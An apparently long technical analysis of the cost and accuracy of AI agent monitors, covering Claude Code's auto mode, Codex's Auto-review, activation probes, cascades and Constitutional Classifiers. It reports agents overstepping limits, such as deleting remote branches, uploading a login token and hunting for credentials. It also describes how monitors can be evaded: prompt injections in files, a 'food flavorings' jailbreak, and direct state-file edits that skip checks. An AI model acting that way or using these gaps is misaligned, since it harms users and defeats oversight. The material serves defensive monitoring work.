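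The size of each step also affects the cost. In a random sample of 250 conversations with Shelley, exe.dev found a median of about 285 tokens of input and 100 of output, far less than the 1,500 and 300 assumed here. With steps that small and tool calls of 50 tokens, the agent's 100-action session would cost $2.54. The monitor that reads the policy and tool calls would cost 17% of that, because it reads the same 5,000-token policy however little the agent does. One pass at the end would cost 12%.

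### When cached text gets cheaper

The illustrative session prices cache reads at a tenth of the fresh price, but newer Claude models have a steeper discount. The table shows everything recalculated at the prices that Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists for the two top models, with the monitor again on the same model as the agent.

| | Illustrative prices | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
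|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-read price as a share of the fresh price | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Agent's own bill | $7.34 | $3.73 | $5.32 |
| Full transcript at every action, no cache | 745% | 1,172% | 1,644% |
| Full transcript at every action, own cache | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| Policy and tool calls at every action, own cache | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Full transcript once, at the end | 14% | 21% | 30% |

Cheap cache reads lower the agent's costs more than those of a monitor that reads fresh text. On Fable 5.2, a single monitoring pass over the same transcript makes up more than twice the share of the bill that it did in the original session. Monitors that use their own cache become slightly cheaper in relative terms.

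Small models offset this if their prices fall faster. With an Opus 5.5 agent and the current Claude Haiku 5.5 as the monitor, reading the policy and tool calls costs 0.4% of the agent's bill. Reading the full transcript at every action costs 14% with caching, and reading it once costs 2.7%. Haiku 5.5 charges five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so splitting the transcript into shorter pieces would reduce the cost of a single reading to about 0.5%, but it could separate two steps that look suspicious only together.

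OpenAI has a similar threshold. According to Alderson, once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges twice the base price for input and 1.5 times for output on the entire call. He says this added 76% to the cost of his 100-turn session on GPT 5.6 Sol. Reading a 740,000-token transcript in a single pass would therefore cost twice the base price.

Batch discounts and fast-mode surcharges also change the ratio of monitor cost to agent cost. Anthropic's half-price batch rate would cut the overhead of the single pass in the original session from 14% to 7%. Running the agent in Anthropic's fast mode, which doubles the price of every kind of token, would halve the overhead of any monitor that still runs at ordinary speed.

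An agent's bill can change for reasons largely unrelated to listed prices. Franzen reports that on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 on a high effort setting cost an average of $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 on its maximum setting cost $12.82 for nearly the same score. A monitor that costs a flat $1 per task would add 15% to the Fable bill and 8% to the Opus bill.

### What to show the monitor

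Reading the history of tool calls accounts for about 6 percentage points of the 10% monitor's overhead, and reading the policy accounts for about 4. If the monitor reads only the policy and the current call, its overhead falls to 5%, but it will miss harm spread across several calls that look harmless individually.

Adding the rest of what the agent writes (the explanation or reasoning next to each call) to the monitor's input raises the overhead from 10% to 16%. Adding the starting prompt and the tool results raises it to 94%. Tool results account for nearly all of the cost, so the operator of a product that checks every action has a good reason to leave them out.

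Showing the monitor only the most recent part of the transcript can cost more than showing it everything, because the start of the window changes at every step and the monitor can't reuse its cache. A monitor that reads the latest 18,000 tokens before each action has to process all of them afresh, which costs $9.00 for the session, or 123% of the agent's bill. Reading the entire transcript from a warm cache costs 90% of the bill, even though the average transcript is six times as long as the window. A window saves money only if it is shorter than about 13,000 tokens at the illustrative prices, or about 5,000 at those of Fable 5.2.

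Trimming an agent's history can also reduce costs by less than it reduces token use. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha et al., 2026) tested 65 policies for shortening the context in nearly 35,000 runs of three open models on coding tasks. With one Qwen model on real GitHub issues, policies that cut token use to about 60% of the original only cut estimated input costs to 71–95%.

Two of those policies differ mainly in timing. Clearing old tool results whenever the context passed a threshold cut the input bill by 29%. Clearing them after every step cut it by only 5%, with a similar success rate, because each rewrite invalidated the cache. On a second benchmark, some policies used far fewer tokens but cost more than doing nothing. These estimates assume that cached text costs a tenth as much as fresh text, so the penalty for rewriting would be larger at the newest prices.

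Keeping text out of a monitor's record from the start is cheaper than removing it later. A record that contains only tool calls grows only at the end, so all of it stays cacheable.

### Verdicts

The figures so far are for a monitor that answers in one word. If it writes a 300-token explanation before each action, its output costs 100 × 300 × $25 per million = $0.75, or about 10 percentage points. The agent's output costs the same, since the agent also writes 300 tokens a turn.

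Ten percentage points barely change an overhead of 745%, but they double the cost of the monitor that reads only tool calls, from 10% to 20%. The cost of a cheap monitor can therefore depend as much on how much it writes as on how much it reads. To save money, an operator could ask for a one-word verdict first and reasons only when the answer is no.

If the operator leaves the explanations in the monitor's prompt to give it access to its earlier reasoning, caching and re-reading them adds another 12 points. Discarding each explanation after use avoids this.

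A monitor can cache its policy but not its verdicts. Giving the two full-transcript monitors the same 5,000-token policy would add 4 points to the cost of the one with caching and 34 points to the cost of the one without. For the single pass at the end, the policy adds only 0.3 points and one 300-token verdict adds only 0.1.

### Checking seven actions in a hundred

An operator might use the full transcript to check only the few actions that seem risky, and run a cheaper check on the rest. Checking 7% of the actions with the full transcript costs a good deal more than 7% of what it would cost to check them all that way.

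A monitor that runs only at actions 8, 22, 36, 50, 64, 78 and 92 reads 759,500 tokens in total. If its cache expires before each check, all of those tokens are charged at the fresh price, which costs $3.80, or 52% of the agent's bill. If the cache lasts between checks, the monitor writes 184,100 tokens to it and re-reads the rest, which costs $1.44, or 20%. Checking all 100 actions with a warm cache cost 90% of the agent's bill, so running 93% fewer checks cuts the cost of monitoring by about two fifths if the cache expires and four fifths if it lasts.

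The cache will often have expired by the next check. In a rough calculation about storage costs, Alderson assumes two minutes per turn, and at that pace 28 minutes pass between checks. An operator who pays for five-minute cache writes then gets no benefit from them, and the overhead rises to 65%. The one-hour cache lowers the overhead to 29%, so it is the better choice for any monitor that runs this irregularly.

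Later checks also cost more, because the transcript is longer. Seven consecutive checks with a warm cache cost 4% of the agent's bill if they cover the first seven actions and 25% if they cover the last seven. In coding work, the actions that are hardest to undo, such as publishing a release, tend to come late.

With a model at a fifth of the price, the evenly spaced checks would cost 10% with an expired cache and 4% with a live one. None of these figures includes the cost of the cheaper check that picks the seven actions.

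### The same monitor on a chat

At the same prices, a single chat turn with 1,000 tokens in, 750 out and no tools costs $0.005 for input and $0.01875 for output, or about 2.4 cents. A monitor that reads all 1,750 tokens once costs 0.875 cents, which adds 37% to the bill, compared with 14% for a single pass over the agent's session.

Per million tokens of finished transcript, the chat model costs its operator $13.57, most of it for output. The agent costs $36.72, because its operator pays for each piece of text again on every later call. One monitoring pass costs $5 per million tokens in both cases, so it adds about 37% to the cost of the chat model and 14% to the cost of the agent.

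The gap between the chat and the agent is wider for a monitor that reads only what the model wrote, again in a single pass. It costs 16% of the chat's bill and 2% of the agent's. A careless design that re-reads earlier text can raise the agent's overhead to 745%, but it can't raise the chat's far past 37%, because a single turn of chat gives the monitor nothing to re-read.

Writing a verdict adds far more to the relative cost of monitoring chat. A 300-token explanation would add 32 percentage points of the model's bill to the cost of monitoring the chat turn, because the monitored model has written only 750 tokens. The chat figure is also sensitive to the length of the answer. Liu and colleagues cite medians of 750 input tokens and 105 output tokens for ordinary text traffic. At those lengths, a single full pass would cost 67% of the model's bill before the monitor had written anything.

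## Checking actions before they run in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex can each call a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions before they run. Otherwise the user has to decide, and users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic launched its system, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month later.

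| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the check | File reads and searches, edits inside the project, commands the user has allowed | Everything the sandbox permits |
| Actions checked | Other shell commands, web requests, external tools, new subagents | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the checker reads | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
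| Checker at launch | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, at low reasoning effort |
| What the checker writes | One token, plus reasoning if the first answer is to block | A decision and a rationale |

Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would allow. In incidents from the company's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster.

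### Which actions reach the checker

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, text search and code navigation, along with any commands the user has allowed. The second covers writes and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. Claude Code runs actions in these two tiers without calling the classifier. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools, launching subagents, and changes to files outside the project. The classifier has to approve these actions before they run.

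Users can undermine this by writing very broad rules. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows nearly anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. So in auto mode, Claude Code ignores such rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a particular test command. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the exemption for project edits also excludes certain protected paths, and edits to those go to the classifier even when a user's rule allows them.

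Codex relies on a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that a command can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Actions within these limits are not reviewed. To go beyond them, the agent must ask for approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewer instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent needs approval when a command requires extra permissions, when the sandbox blocks a network connection, or when it tries to edit a file outside the permitted folders or open a new website in the browser. Some calls to external tools also need approval.

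*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with a snapshot from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. The reviewer ran on 7.2% of all actions and blocked 0.07%. These proportions depend on the work and the user's sandbox setup.

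The two systems differ most on ordinary shell commands. When an agent runs a project's tests, for example, Claude Code sends the command to the classifier unless a rule already allows it. Codex runs them without review as long as they stay inside the sandbox. A sandbox is ordinary software and uses no tokens, so each command it can safely contain saves a model call.

For the same reason, OpenAI advises users whose agents trigger too many reviews to change the boundary before changing the reviewer's instructions. Users can make specific extra folders writable, such as a scratch directory or a neighboring repository the agent needs, and allow precise commands, such as "cargo test", which runs a Rust project's tests. OpenAI warns against allowing everything that starts with "python" or "curl", a tool for transferring data over the network, because this would remove the boundary that Auto-review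 is supposed to guard. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed all commands beginning with "python".

### What the checker reads

The auto mode classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and all tool results. Since launch, Anthropic has added the project's standing instructions to the input and removed read-only tool calls such as file searches.

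Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the classifier judges the action itself and isn't misled by a confident justification. An agent might write, for example, that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier.

Tool results can contain prompt injections, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page to take control of the agent. If the classifier read the same text, it could be influenced too. In Anthropic's example, a file contains instructions to post the project's secret keys to a web address for "validation". The classifier never sees the file, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for one. A separate probe scans tool results for injections before the agent reads them.

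Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It performed worse on the company's set of overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. The test added both at once, so it can't show which of them lowered performance. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to judge and gives the agent less room to influence the verdict. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

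These reasons concern security and accuracy, and the large savings are a side effect. In the 100-action session priced earlier, adding the starting prompt and tool results raised a monitor's cost from 16% to 94% of the agent's bill. In Anthropic's test, the shorter, cheaper transcript also gave better results, although operators usually expect to pay more for a more accurate monitor.

OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, reads a compact transcript that includes relevant tool results and the progress updates that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. The reviewer therefore has more information about the situation, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving some commands. They don't report a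 test with tool results removed, so the two companies' choices are hard to compare directly.

A bug fix in *codex-rs*, part of Codex's source code, shows why a reviewer might need tool results. The reviewer's transcript has a limited token budget, and if the user's messages alone exceeded it, Codex used to replace the whole transcript with a one-line placeholder. The reviewer could then lose the recent tool call and result that explained what it was being asked to approve, especially for network requests. Codex now keeps a shortened transcript.

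The budget also keeps each review from getting more expensive as the session goes on.

Subagents need extra checks because the classifier relies on the user's messages to decide what the user has authorized. A subagent's instructions come from the main agent but appear in its transcript as the user's request, so anything it was told to do looks approved. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. It then checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews its work at the end, in case something the subagent read had hijacked it. Each delegated task thus adds at least two checks.

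### Two stages and one cache

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and users can choose another model. For many sessions, Anthropic's server does the check as part of the agent's model requests, so Claude Code makes no separate classifier calls.

*Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) describes a code change of 16 April that replaced the model name "gpt-5.4" in Auto-review's settings with the less informative "codex-auto-review". The new name did not necessarily mean a new model, since Trębacz and colleagues still described the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort two weeks later. In their tests, more powerful models were better at both spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

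Auto mode reduces output tokens by splitting each check into two stages. In the first, the classifier outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to block if in doubt. The check ends there if the classifier allows the action; otherwise, the same model checks the action again, reasoning before it decides. The two prompts differ only in the final instruction, so the second stage reads nearly all of its prompt from the cache that the first stage has just written.

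In the earlier session, explaining every verdict doubled the cost of the monitor that read a 5,000-token policy and the tool calls, from 10% to 20% of the agent's bill. On real traffic, auto mode's first stage flags about 8.5% of harmless actions. If the monitor reasoned only about those, the second stage would add 12 cents, or 1.6% of the agent's bill, instead of the 10% that explaining every verdict adds. About 5 of the 12 cents are for reading the prompt again. Without the shared cache, that re-reading would cost 53 cents, and the second stage would add 8% of the bill.

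Skipping reads and project edits cuts the cost of monitoring further. Suppose 40 of the 100 actions are reads or searches, 20 are edits inside the project, and the other 40, evenly spaced, go to the classifier. If the classifier's record also omits reads, the two stages together cost about 31 cents, or 4% of the agent's bill.

This estimate assumes that the classifier costs as much per token as the agent, so a cheaper model would lower it. Auto mode's default list of blocked actions now has dozens of entries, and a longer policy would raise the estimate, to about 8% at 15,000 tokens.

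The estimate also assumes that the cache lasts between checks. At two minutes per action, the pace Alderson assumed, the 40 checks would be five minutes apart on average, and Anthropic's default cache expires after five minutes. If it expired before every check, the first stage alone would cost $1.92, or 26% of the agent's bill. So the agent's speed could affect the cost of checking it more than the policy's length does.

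Anthropic reports only "a small number of extra tokens per tool call" and gives no percentage (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Codex makes fewer checks than auto mode but reads more for each. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, about seven actions in the same session would need review. If each review read 10,000 tokens at the fresh-input price and wrote 300, the total would be 40 cents, or 5.5% of the agent's bill. That is close to the estimate for auto mode, though Codex's reviewer runs about a sixth as often. The 10,000 tokens are a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. If seven evenly spaced reviews each read the full transcript without a live cache, they would cost 52% of the agent's bill.

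Codex can also avoid resending what the reviewer has already read. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) explains that the first review includes the full compact transcript, while follow-up reviews include only new items, typically fewer than ten. After the main agent's history is compacted, the next review starts again with a full transcript. The reviewer's model still has to take the earlier items into account, but it can read them from its cache. OpenAI's recent models keep cached text for at least 30 minutes, which is just long enough to last from one review to the next if seven reviews are spread evenly over a 100-action session at two minutes per action.

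The number of reviews is a poor measure of their cost. In the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user reported that the reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models the team had chosen. The team's dashboard showed 12,092 total turns for the month. One reply suggested that the reviewer might be investigating a large codebase before each approval.

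A simpler explanation may be that each request to leave the sandbox counts as a separate turn for the reviewer, while the main agent can take dozens of actions in one turn. One of Codex's limits on repeated denials covers the last 50 reviews within a single turn, so OpenAI evidently expects some turns to contain that many. Counted this way, the reviewer in the example above would have seven turns to the agent's one and still cost only 5.5% as much. The user gave no token counts or costs, so we can't tell from the thread whether the reviews were expensive.

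### How often the checkers are wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to an outside destination.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first stage correctly flagged. The share of overeager actions that get through rises by a factor of about two and a half, and the share of data leaks triples.

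The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These cases are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, an agent told to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) might overwrite the branch's history, which is related to the request but not authorized by it.

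Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. Its safety tests are mostly synthetic. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful sessions. This standard is easier to meet than catching each harmful action, because a rejection anywhere in the session counts.

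Auto-review's miss rate was 9.7% on invented cases, and auto mode's was 17% on real ones, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, tested both systems against the same attacks. It gave the agents 72 tasks containing prompt injections and tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

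Most of that difference probably comes from the agents rather than the checkers. With approvals switched off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against the Claude models. Auto-review therefore appears to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Auto mode had almost no such attacks to stop, so the experiment is a weak test of its classifier.

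### What unchecked reads and edits can hide

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. The user's goal was clear in each prompt, but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. The gap was widest in tasks to clean up old files and resources, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agents edited state files directly, which had an equivalent effect without triggering a check.

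Checking the edits as well would not have been enough to fix the results, because the classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions it judged. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. These rates come from tasks designed to be difficult and from the version of auto mode available in its first weeks, so they don't predict performance in everyday use.

Exempting reads saves many checks, since reading files made up 35% of tool calls in the Copilot data. But reading can itself be harmful. Anthropic wants auto mode to block incidents like one in which an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Under the published rules, an agent that did this with Claude Code's built-in search tool would not trigger a check until it tried to use the credentials it found, which would already be in the transcript.

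Claude Code now asks the user whether to allow reads outside the project the first time the agent tries one, a check added since then. Sessions that run without a user present skip the question. Codex's default sandbox also lets the agent read files, but the agent has no network access, so it can't send their contents anywhere until a reviewer approves.

Leaving reads out of the classifier's record also makes later actions harder to judge. If an agent reads a confidential customer list and then posts a summary on a public page, the record includes the summary but not its source. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with identifiers. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented.

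The missing facts can cause false alarms as well as misses. Auto mode blocks commands that delete a whole folder if the folder's name is stored in a variable whose value the classifier hasn't seen. The agent can get the deletion approved by writing out the exact path, but this takes another attempt and another check.

Scripts are another weak point. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can examine the code, because it was part of an earlier tool call. If the script was already in the project, the classifier sees the command that starts it but not what the script does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) instead describes an approval system that considers a command's consequences. The surrounding software treats each command as a transaction and rolls it back if the approval system blocks it. Rollback would work for a deleted file but not for a sent email.

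Anthropic's solution is to give the classifier specific facts instead of the full tool results. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs a quick status check on the repository and tells the classifier what would be lost. Before the agent uploads code, Claude Code tells the classifier whether the destination is public or private. These facts use far fewer tokens than the 1,500 tokens of tool results per action in the earlier session, and they come from Claude Code itself, so they are harder for an attacker to fake.

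After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic's main change was to add more context of this kind. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Codex has a similar gap because Auto-review does not check what happens inside the sandbox. A scheming agent, one that deliberately hides its aims, could do damage there without making a request, or could make a request that looks harmless. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review is not a defense against such an agent and recommend also using other kinds of monitoring, including monitors that read the agent's reasoning.

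## Probes, classifiers and cascades

Auto mode and Auto-review both use a language model to read a prompt at every check. A probe avoids most of the cost of that reading because the agent's own model has already processed the text. Probes are usually less accurate than the best reviewer models, so companies mainly use them to decide which cases need a more expensive check.

### How a probe works

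Each layer of a language model produces several thousand activations for every token. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by running the model on examples labeled harmful or harmless and fitting the probe to the activations, without changing the model.

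The operator still has to turn thousands of token scores into one decision. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. In use, the system keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

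They estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier as small as Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. By the same rule of thumb, two operations per parameter, the 27B model itself performs 54 billion per token. Using the probe to score all 200,000 tokens of the 100-action session priced earlier would therefore take less arithmetic than the model performs for two tokens.

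Probing takes almost no extra compute when an agent re-reads text. The model doesn't recompute activations for text that comes from the cache, so a probe scores each token only once. But the operator has to save the running score along with the cached text, or the probe's final score will cover only the new tokens.

### Who can run one

*Undercurrent* describes the engineering work needed to connect a probe to a live model in vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The server processes tokens from many requests in one batch, so it has to work out at every step which activations belong to which request. An order to stop arrives at least one token late. If the server waits for the probe, a slow probe can delay every request in the batch. The delay depends on how many tokens the probe checks and how long each check takes, not on the size of the model. A probe can also run alongside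 the model without delaying it, but then it can only observe.

All of this requires access to the server. Customers who use a closed model through its provider's interface receive its text but not its activations, so they can't train or run a probe on it. They could feed the transcript to an open model and probe that instead, but they would be paying for a second model to read everything, which is the cost a probe is supposed to avoid. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware, as Pegatron did with GLM, can probe the model directly.

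### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on the cases that the cheap one flags:

cost = cheap monitor + (escalation rate × expensive monitor)

The table gives costs for two escalation rates and two kinds of cheap monitor, as percentages of the cost of running the expensive monitor on everything.

| Cheap monitor | 10% escalated | 5.5% escalated |
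|---|---|---|
| Classifier that costs a third as much as the expensive monitor | 43% | 39% |
| Probe that costs almost nothing | 10% | 5.5% |

Nearly halving the escalation rate saves little when the first stage is a classifier, because most of the money goes to running the classifier. The same reduction nearly halves the cost when the first stage is a probe, because escalations then account for the whole cost.

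When real incidents are rare, false positives determine that rate. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is a real incident, and the cheap monitor flags 95% of incidents and 5% of harmless exchanges. In a million exchanges, it escalates 95 incidents and 49,995 false alarms. If the number of incidents doubled, the expensive monitor's workload would grow by 0.2%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would cut it almost in half.

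These false alarms use computing time but don't interrupt the user, so the first monitor can raise far more of them than would be acceptable from a monitor that blocks actions itself. Probe-first cascades of this kind go back to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as those about medical problems. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe on the open model Llama-3.3-70B caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model tested caught 55%, so neither is good enough to work alone.

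The probe caught many more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest using it at those rates as a first filter. They estimate that a probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a language model monitor, but that saving applies only to the probe by itself. If the probe escalates 20% to 40% of harmless traffic, the operator still needs at least a fifth of the compute it would take to run the language model monitor on everything.

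### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 to protect Claude against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training. It mainly wanted to prevent Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules on what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%.

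That system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and attackers exploited this separation. For example, they told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but took more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced that classifier with a probe.

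| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attack queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

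The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier alone. The reduction is eightfold relative to the cascade of two classifiers and about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the previous classifiers' compute, not of Claude's. Anthropic estimates that the final system would use roughly 1% as much compute as the model itself if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

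The cascade formula reproduces the eightfold figure. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the exchange classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was about 43% of the exchange classifier's cost. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month. If the probe's own cost is ignored, the cascade with the small classifier costs about 8 times as much as the one with the probe (43 / 5.5).

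Cunningham and colleagues first cut costs threefold by using a newer exchange classifier and more efficient software. Putting the small classifier in front of the exchange classifier brought the total reduction to 5.4-fold, so the cascade contributed a factor of about 1.8.

The reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05%. The paper's own comparison uses the previous generation, which refuses 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs that came just before it.

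The final system also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability found in about 1,700 hours of attacks. The counts for the last three designs were one, two and five, so the designs are hard to distinguish statistically. The evidence that the probe reduced the system's cost is much stronger than the evidence that it improved safety.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. Anthropic writes that the probe appears to pick up things the classifier can't. However, Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model computes its activations from the text it reads, so they can't contain any information about the outcome that the full text lacks. An ideal text monitor would therefore do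 at least as well as any probe. Probes have the advantage of extracting some of that information with very little data and computing.

### Finding a short request in a long prompt

A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt is easy to defeat with padding. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 50-token request for help with a cyberattack contributes about 0.006% of the average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested this by hiding such requests in prompts filled with code. Among probes trained only on short prompts, one that took a plain average missed 99% of the hidden attacks, and an attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

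Using the highest score in the prompt instead of the average prevents this dilution, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high score by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the Google DeepMind researchers took weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and used the highest one.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer |
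|---|---|---|
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3% | 6% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42% | 21% |

The new design solves the length problem but is still weak against attacks that take more interpretation. Training an attention probe on long prompts handled length about as well, but it increased training costs 22-fold because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

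The researchers also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags those above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and errors fell further when the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Most settings have overlapping error bars, so the differences in accuracy are uncertain, but the difference in cost is too large to be noise. The study covers only prompts about cyberattacks and doesn't examine what the model writes in response.

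### Choosing what to escalate

McKenzie and colleagues ranked the conversations in each batch by probe score and escalated those nearest the middle, where they expected the probe to be least certain. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so high-stakes and harmless conversations mixed in the middle of the ranking. If only one in 10,000 were high-stakes, the middle would contain only harmless conversations, and the rule would use every escalation on them.

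A probe can also be confidently wrong. In one test conversation, a user asked how best to damage someone's car, and the probe was sure that this was low-stakes. Ranking by uncertainty put the conversation 100th out of 128, too low for escalation. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, use this example to argue that a cascade should escalate the cases where the expensive monitor would actually improve the verdict. They define the value of escalating as:

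delegation value = expensive monitor's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

The correct label is unknown in live use, so an additional probe is trained to estimate this value from the activations. The system escalates whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set with a statistical test on separate data, which guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the escalation rate will stay within a budget.

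In 500 trials with a budget of 30% and 90% confidence, the escalation rate exceeded the budget in 3% of trials with a strong, expensive monitor and 4% with a weak one. The method can also leave part of the budget unused. When the second monitor was worse than the probe on average, the escalation rate stopped at about 35% even with a budget of 80%.

An operator can instead guarantee accuracy and let the escalation rate vary. With a target of 80% accuracy, the method fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for simply choosing a threshold that met the target on the same data. The method escalated 45% of cases on average, compared with 21% for the simpler approach, and in about a third of trials it found no threshold it could certify.

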